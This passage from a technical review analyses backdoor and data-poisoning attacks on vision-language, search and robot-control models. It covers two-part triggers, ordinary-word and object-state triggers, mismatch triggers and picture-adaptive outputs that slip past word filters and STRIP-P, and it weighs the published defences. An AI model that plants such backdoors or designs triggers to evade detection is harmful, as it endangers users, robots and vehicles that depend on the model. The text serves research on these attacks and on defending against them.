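\phi_T=\tfrac12(0.95)+\tfrac12(0.94)=0.945
$$

$$
\phi_I=\tfrac12(0.01)+\tfrac12(0)=0.005
$$

$$
\mathcal{I}=0.55+0.39-0.55-0.40=-0.01
$$

The text accounts for 0.945 of the total effect of 0.95. A perfect two-part trigger would leave the score at −0.40 with either part alone and raise it to 0.55 with both. Each part would then have an attribution of 0.475, and the interaction would be 0.95.

The measured values resemble those in the worked case. When the image part of the trigger was a white box and both parts appeared in 5% of the training examples, the text had an attribution of 0.9532, the image had 0.0045, and the interaction was −0.0086. Using a stop sign instead gave similar results. These figures are differences between similarity scores, not percentages, so the text attribution for the stop sign can slightly exceed 1.

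Qitong Wang and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as redundancy or interference between the parts. I would call it redundancy, because in the worked case the text alone already produces the attacker's picture and the image part adds nothing further. The interaction is then the image's small separate effect with a minus sign, which can occur without the two parts hindering each other.

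The measures also work with success rates. After training on examples with one part of the trigger missing, VL-Trojan on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 9.3% of the time with the text alone, 0.0% with the image alone and 98.8% with both. If the rate without a trigger was also zero, the attributions are 54.05 points for the text and 44.75 for the image, with an interaction of 89.5. By this standard, the backdoor comes close to requiring both parts of the trigger.

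### A pair of glasses as the image part

The image part had a larger attribution when it was a pair of eyeglasses pasted onto the face. At the same 5% rate, it was 0.1063, compared with 0.8907 for the text, and the interaction was −0.2185. Rearranging the formulas separates the two effects that the attribution averages:

$$
v(I)-v(\varnothing)=\phi_I-\tfrac12\mathcal{I}\approx0.216
$$

$$
v(I,T)-v(T)=\phi_I+\tfrac12\mathcal{I}\approx-0.003
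$$

In these tests, the glasses had a noticeable effect when they were the only trigger, but added nothing when the text trigger was also present.

Part of the 0.216 score may come from the pasted glasses remaining in the output rather than from the backdoor. Qitong Wang and colleagues trained the editor to return ordinary faces unchanged, so it may also return a face with the glasses still on it. If the normal result used for comparison has no glasses, the output will match it less well and the score will rise, even if no cat appears. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the glasses activated the backdoor. Measuring how often a cat appears would separate the two effects.

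They also checked whether text dominated only because their image triggers were too weak. When trained as separate triggers, the white box, the glasses and the stop sign succeeded 77.6%, 60.9% and 69.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger. The image triggers were weaker but clearly usable, so this experiment is better evidence that text dominates than the tests with LLaVA-1.5.

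In half of the experiments, the training data also taught the editor to respond to the image part alone, with as many examples as for the text alone. The white box still had an attribution of only 0.0060 at the 5% rate. A shortcut through the text can't explain this, because those examples contained no text trigger and the editor could get them right only by detecting the box. The conflict with the 77.6% might come from differences in the amount of training or poisoned data. Resolving it would be useful, because adding examples with only the image part ought to be the easiest way to prevent a collapse.

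All of these experiments use one editor, trained on faces with captions instead of real edit instructions. Text might matter less in models that control robots, which may receive one instruction for a whole task but a new camera image at every step. This would give an image trigger many more chances to activate the backdoor. A driving attack called BadVLMDriver, listed in *BackdoorVLM*, relies on a physical object in view of the camera.

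### Activating a text backdoor through a picture

An image may activate a backdoor that a model learned only from text. In *Under the Skin*, Jiawen Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took vision-language models that already had a text backdoor and searched for images that would activate it, without changing the models or putting the trigger in the prompt.

Models such as LLaVA join the connector's output for an image and the word embeddings into one sequence, and the language model processes the whole sequence in the same way. A backdoor that responds to the embedding of a trigger word should therefore also respond when a picture produces that embedding.

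Jiawen Wang and colleagues tested the idea on models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. In what appears to be the main test, they replaced about 10% of a plain black image's embeddings with the trigger's, instead of looking for an actual picture. The table shows how often four of the models then gave the attacker's response to a clean prompt.

| Model | Target response | Plain black image | With the trigger's embedding inserted |
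|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | Refusal | 2.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | Negative reply | 4.0% | 92.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna (7B) | Refusal | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | Refusal | 10.0% | 9.5% |

The effect varies widely, even between models that combine text and images in the same way. The plain image is an essential control, because adding any picture can evidently change the replies of a model whose backdoor was planted with text-only examples. One such model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, gave negative replies to 3.5% of clean prompts without a picture and 78.1% with a black one.

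Finding a real picture that works is much harder than inserting an embedding directly. A vision encoder can't produce every possible embedding, and the pictures had to stay close to ordinary photographs. The researchers searched for small changes to 100 photographs for each of eight backdoored models. They found a working picture in 239 of 800 attempts, or 30%. They succeeded at least once on five models, but on two of those for only 4 of the 100 photographs. For the Gemma model in the table, they found none, although inserting the embedding directly had worked 92.5% of the time.

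The introduction's figure of "up to 330%" is the method's relative improvement in attack success for one model. It could mean a rise from 20% to 86% or from 1% to 4.3%.

An attacker with the model's weights could also search for an ordinary adversarial example, a picture that forces the target response without using the backdoor. Running the same search on a clean copy of each model would show how many of the 239 pictures depend on the backdoor.

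These attacks still threaten models defended by prompt filtering, because the prompt contains no trigger for the filter to remove. Retraining the language model to remove the text backdoor should stop both text and image triggers, since the image only activates the backdoor planted during text training.

Jiawen Wang and colleagues suggest cross-attention as another defence. In this design, used by Llama 3.2, the picture's embeddings stay out of the text sequence and the model accesses them through separate layers. Inserting the trigger changed the attack's success rate by at most 2 percentage points in the eight comparisons they report for refusals and negative replies. The refusal result is informative because the original text trigger still worked up to 98.0% of the time with a black image. For negative replies, the text trigger itself succeeded at most 28.5% of the time once the image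 was present, so there was little backdoor left to activate. Results from one model are also limited evidence for choosing an architecture, and the researchers note that attackers might target the cross-attention layers directly.

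## Ordinary words, objects and mismatches as triggers

A filter that checks for odd words or unusual patches will miss a trigger made of normal content. Neither the word "black" in a product search nor an upside-down cup on a kitchen counter looks suspicious. But ordinary words and objects also appear in inputs the attacker hasn't altered.

Suppose a trigger word occurs in 2% of 10,000 normal queries and the backdoor fires in 90% of those. The number of queries that return the attacker's output is

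$$
10{,}000\times0.02\times0.90=180
$$

If the 180 affected queries each come from a different user and one user in a hundred reports the problem, the chance of at least one report is $1-0.99^{180}$, or about 84%. Lowering the success rate to 10% would leave 20 affected users and reduce that chance to 18%. A trigger that occurs by chance in one query in a million would probably never appear in the same 10,000 queries.

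Whether the 180 count as accidents depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker promoting a product needs ordinary users to activate the backdoor, much as a hidden logo depends on a relevant edit request. But if the attacker wants a robot to fail at a chosen moment, earlier failures don't help and give the owner a reason to investigate.

### A common word in a search

In *Stealthy and Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked search models that take a picture and a description of how the result should differ from it. A shopper might submit a photograph of a dress and ask for it in black. The backdoored model then returns the attacker's product because the request contains the trigger word "black".

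That example is an illustration. The main search experiments used the word "red" for clothing and "flower" for everyday photographs, with a picture of Hello Kitty as the target. The table shows how often the target appeared among the top results when the query contained the trigger word. The second column is calculated from the reported numbers of examples.

| How the attacker poisons the data | Share of examples with the word that point to the target | Photographs, top 5 | Clothing, top 50 |
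|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels every example with the word | 100% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Relabels some of them | 60% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Adds altered copies of other examples | 38% | 56.6% | 32.9% |
| Adds examples written by a language model | 38% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The last three rows use the same number of poisoned examples (70 out of about 28,000 for the photographs), so the overall poisoning rate can't explain the differences between them. Unlike a rare word, a common word already occurs in clean examples, where it leads to correct results, and these examples compete with the poisoned ones.

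Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure in the last row to the quality of the generated examples. Something else may also have gone wrong, because the model's top-5 score on ordinary queries fell from 70.5% to 61.7%. That is a large drop for 70 added examples, while the altered copies lowered the score by only 2.5 points.

They also developed a way to adjust the success rate, because a very high one could make users suspicious. The attacker makes faint changes to the pictures in the poisoned training examples, but not to users' own pictures. If these changes already push the model towards the target, training has little error left to correct, and the model learns less from the trigger word. Changes in the opposite direction make the picture less helpful and the word more important. With every example relabelled, pushing towards the target could reduce top-10 success on the photographs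 from 100% to 5.2%.

### An object in an unusual state

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks π0, an open model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The trigger is part of the scene in front of the robot. It can be an object in a certain state, such as an inverted cup or an open drawer, or something in the background, such as a potted plant.

π0 generates a movement by flow matching. It starts from random numbers $\varepsilon$ and shifts them step by step towards a movement $A$. During training, the intermediate point at time $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1, and the direction to learn are

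$$
A^\tau=(1-\tau)\varepsilon+\tau A\qquad\qquad \frac{dA^\tau}{d\tau}=A-\varepsilon
$$

If one number starts at 0.2 and should end at 1.0, the direction is 0.8 and the halfway point is 0.6. The attacker trains the model so that the early steps lead toward a different movement when the trigger is present. One version sends the arm to a fixed pose, and a subtler version shifts the movement slightly so that the gripper misses the object.

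An and colleagues argue that later steps amplify the early error, but later steps could also correct it. Suppose the number has reached 0.7 at the halfway point instead of 0.6. If the model's target were still 1.0, it would use a direction of 0.6 for the remaining half and arrive exactly at 1.0. The attack's success suggests that the poisoned training also changes the later steps, or that the early steps determine which of several possible movements the model makes.

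The table gives success rates for the subtler version on four groups of simulated tasks. The last column is for BadVLA, an earlier attack that the researchers adapted to π0.

| Tasks | White block | Object state | Background object | Object state, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 86.7% | 64.4% | 88.9% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.5% | 73.1% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
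| LIBERO-Spatial | 91.1% | 91.1% | 100.0% | 13.4% |

With a white block as the trigger, BadVLA reached at least 95% on every group, so the ordinary trigger was much harder for it to use. An and colleagues suggest this is because a good vision model treats an upright and an inverted cup as nearly the same, while BadVLA needs the model to distinguish them.

The paper counts an attack as successful if the task fails with the trigger present, which would include ordinary failures. But a version trained without the backdoor objective had an attack success rate of 0.0% on LIBERO-10, although it failed 15.6% of those tasks without a trigger. The reported rate therefore presumably excludes ordinary failures.

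The cup's orientation mattered a good deal. On LIBERO-Goal, the attack's success rate was near 10% when the cup was upright or lying on its side. This is low, but upright cups are common, so they could still cause more failures than inverted ones. Suppose an upright cup causes 5 extra failures per 100 tasks and is visible in 500 of 1,000 tasks, while an inverted cup is visible in 10. The upright cups would cause 25 failures and the inverted ones at most 10. Testing an unmodified π0 with the same cups would show whether the backdoor causes the failures or the extra object simply gets in the way.

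### A question that contradicts the picture

A trigger can also be a mismatch between two inputs that are each normal on their own. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to give a fixed answer when the question doesn't match the picture. For example, a question about a red curtain activates the backdoor if the curtain in the picture is white. The models answer normally when the question matches the picture.

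The mismatches involved colours or objects and were made by either changing a word in the question or editing the picture. Three vision-language models checked each pair, and at least two had to agree that what the question mentioned was absent from the picture. With 250 poisoned examples added to 5,000 clean ones, attacks using altered questions succeeded at least 99.2% of the time across four models and two datasets. Attacks using altered pictures succeeded between 91.0% and 98.6% of the time.

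These rates are generous, because Zhong and colleagues try several mismatches for each original pair and count a success if any of them works. If each of four mismatches worked 60% of the time independently, the reported rate would be

$$
1-0.4^4\approx97\%
$$

They also calculate a rate per mismatch, which is the better guide to what a single question would do.

The models didn't learn to detect contradictions in general. Those trained on colour mismatches responded to at most 21% of object mismatches, and usually far fewer. Some models' responses also depended on how the mismatch was made. Llama 3.2 Vision, trained on recoloured pictures from the GQA dataset, responded to 95.0% of new recoloured pictures but only 40.2% of mismatches made by altering the question. It may have partly learned to recognise traces of the recolouring.

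Accidental activation takes two forms here. The backdoor can fire although the question and picture match, which happened in up to 6.8% of matching colour questions in one test with 2% poisoning. It can also fire because a user makes a real mistake. Zhong and colleagues mention children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind users and blurry photographs. Imagine 10,000 questions, of which 2,000 mention a colour and 40 get it wrong. If all 40 activate the backdoor, the other 1,960 would still cause more trouble at the worst measured rate:

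$$
1{,}960\times0.068\approx133
$$

Adding more matching examples to the training data reduced this error on LLaVA from over 4% to under 0.5%, but it also lowered the attack's success with altered pictures by up to about 5 points. An attacker can therefore prevent most mistaken activations but not users' own mistakes.

### Graffiti and a change of language

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined two ordinary features. An image generator added graffiti to walls in a driving model's camera images, and the question about the scene was in Chinese instead of English. The model then began its answer with the attacker's text.

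The abstract pairs a 10% poisoning rate with 90% success, but the 90% is the larger model's average over three poisoning rates.

| Trigger on the larger model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% | 11.7% |
| Chinese only | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Both | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90.0% |

The language change accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, which is consistent with the dominance of text in other two-part triggers. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test used only about 20 triggered inputs. If so, the Wilson interval for a 100% success rate runs from about 84% to 100%, and the difference between 95% and 90% means very little.

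The combined backdoor never activated on clean inputs in the larger model. The rates reported for the other attacks suggest that the clean test set had somewhat under 200 inputs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. A more important problem is that the results for each part alone come from models trained on only that part, so they don't show how the combined backdoor responds to a Chinese question without graffiti. If it activates anyway, as many two-part backdoors do, every passenger who speaks Chinese to the car would trigger it. Testing the combined backdoor with both parts, each part alone, and neither part would settle this.

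### Answers that fit the picture

A search for a red dress that returns Hello Kitty attracts attention, even though the trigger "red" is an ordinary word. Tran and Nguyen's Phantasia attack instead varies its output with the image. When the trigger is present, the model answers a hidden question the attacker chose in advance. In their driving example, a user asks for the closest object and the model names the second closest.

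The attack trains two copies of a model, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to answer the hidden question when someone asks it. The student learns to give the same answers to triggered pictures even when the user asks something else, and to use the same parts of the picture as the teacher.

On a set of general-knowledge questions, BLIP gave the attacker's kind of answer to 73.1% of triggered pictures and 1.9% of clean ones. A much simpler training method, adapted to the same hidden question, reached 72.7%, so the choice of target seems to matter more than the two-model training.

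Success is hard to measure when the correct malicious answer changes with every picture. For captions, the hidden task was to write an advertising slogan. The success rate was 20.4% under a strict comparison with reference slogans, but 100% when a language model was used to judge whether the outputs followed the attacker's task.

Phantasia's trigger is faint random noise, which Tran and Nguyen chose partly because cameras produce it in poor light. Like other ordinary triggers, it can therefore appear in a picture without an attacker adding it. A 1.9% rate on standard test photographs doesn't show how often the backdoor would fire on pictures taken indoors at night.

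Fitting the output to the picture defeats checks that look for a fixed or unnatural sentence. The word filter that removed TrojVLM's phrase removed nothing from Phantasia's answers. A second check, STRIP-P, mixes the picture with others and measures how much the output changes. It caught two earlier attacks whose outputs barely changed. It caught Phantasia only when the hidden question called for the wrong kind of answer for the task, such as "A house" where a full caption was expected.

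A detector therefore has to check whether the answer is correct for the user's question. This is easy if someone asks how many people are in a photograph and the model replies "blue and white". It is much harder if the model names the wrong car, because the detector has to understand the scene about as well as the model should. A second, independently trained model could answer the same question, and any disagreement could be flagged for review, but ordinary mistakes by either model would cause false alarms.

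### Retraining and other defences

Fine-tuning on clean data worked best against the common word. On the photographs, five more passes over clean data reduced the attack's top-5 success rate from 100% to about 10%, but the rate stayed above 60% if the attacker had altered the poisoned training pictures to strengthen the word's effect. For the version of FlowHijack that sends the robot arm to a fixed pose, 10,000 steps of clean training reduced the success rate on LIBERO-Goal from 100% to 67.7%.

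For mismatched questions and pictures, fine-tuning on 500 clean examples lowered success by about 10 points at most, from 91.0% to 81.0%. (The paper's defence results carry different labels from its main results, but the starting rates identify this case as edited objects on LLaVA.)

One possible reason is that the clean search data contained "flower" with correct results, which contradicts the backdoor. The robot's clean data probably had few inverted cups, and ordinary question sets seldom ask about things that aren't there. The models and amounts of training also differ, so this is only a guess. A defender could easily test it, without knowing the exact trigger, by adding questions about absent objects with honest answers, or scenes with familiar objects in odd positions.

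Other defences had mixed results:

- An instruction telling the model not to answer misleading or unsafe questions did nothing useful against mismatches, and success often rose slightly.
- Rejecting robot movements that ended more than 10 cm from the right place cut the fixed-pose attack from 100% to 17.8%, but the subtler version only to 82.2%. A simulator knows the right place, whereas a real robot has to estimate it.
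- Comparing training pairs by CLIP distance failed to separate poisoned clothing examples from clean ones. That test used the word "tank" with a target picture chosen to resemble it. Hello Kitty as the result for "red" might have been easier to find.

Wang and colleagues do not report testing any defence against the graffiti attack. The attack makes the model's answers begin with fixed text, so an output filter would be an obvious defence to try.

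### What claims of stealth measure

These papers call their attacks stealthy on quite different evidence. None of the main experiments had people look for the trigger. Visibility would be the wrong test for ordinary content, because anyone can see graffiti on a wall. A useful study would have people judge whether anything seems wrong when they see the input and output together. They would probably accept the graffiti but notice a fixed answer unrelated to the question.

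A filter's failure to catch an attack is evidence only about that filter and the trigger-target pair tested. Users may still notice the attack. Phantasia's advertising slogans, for example, pass the word filter, but someone who asked for a description of a photograph can tell that a slogan doesn't describe it.

Whether clean performance looks unchanged depends on the metric. With the graffiti backdoor, the larger driving model's average BLEU-1, which counts words shared with a reference answer, rose from 57.1 to 63.6, while CIDEr, which gives more weight to informative phrases, fell from 3.10 to 3.00. Wang and colleagues suggest that backdoor training makes the model more robust. But most of the other attacks they tested also raised BLEU-1, so extra training may be the simpler explanation.

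When the trigger is a common word, the usual clean score leaves out the inputs that would expose the attack. Zhang and colleagues removed every query containing the trigger word before measuring normal performance. In the clothing test, "red" occurred in 491 of 6,016 queries. With every training example relabelled, the Hello Kitty target reached the top ten for 97.8% of those 491, or about 480. A tester who ran the whole set would therefore see it in roughly one search in 12 or 13.
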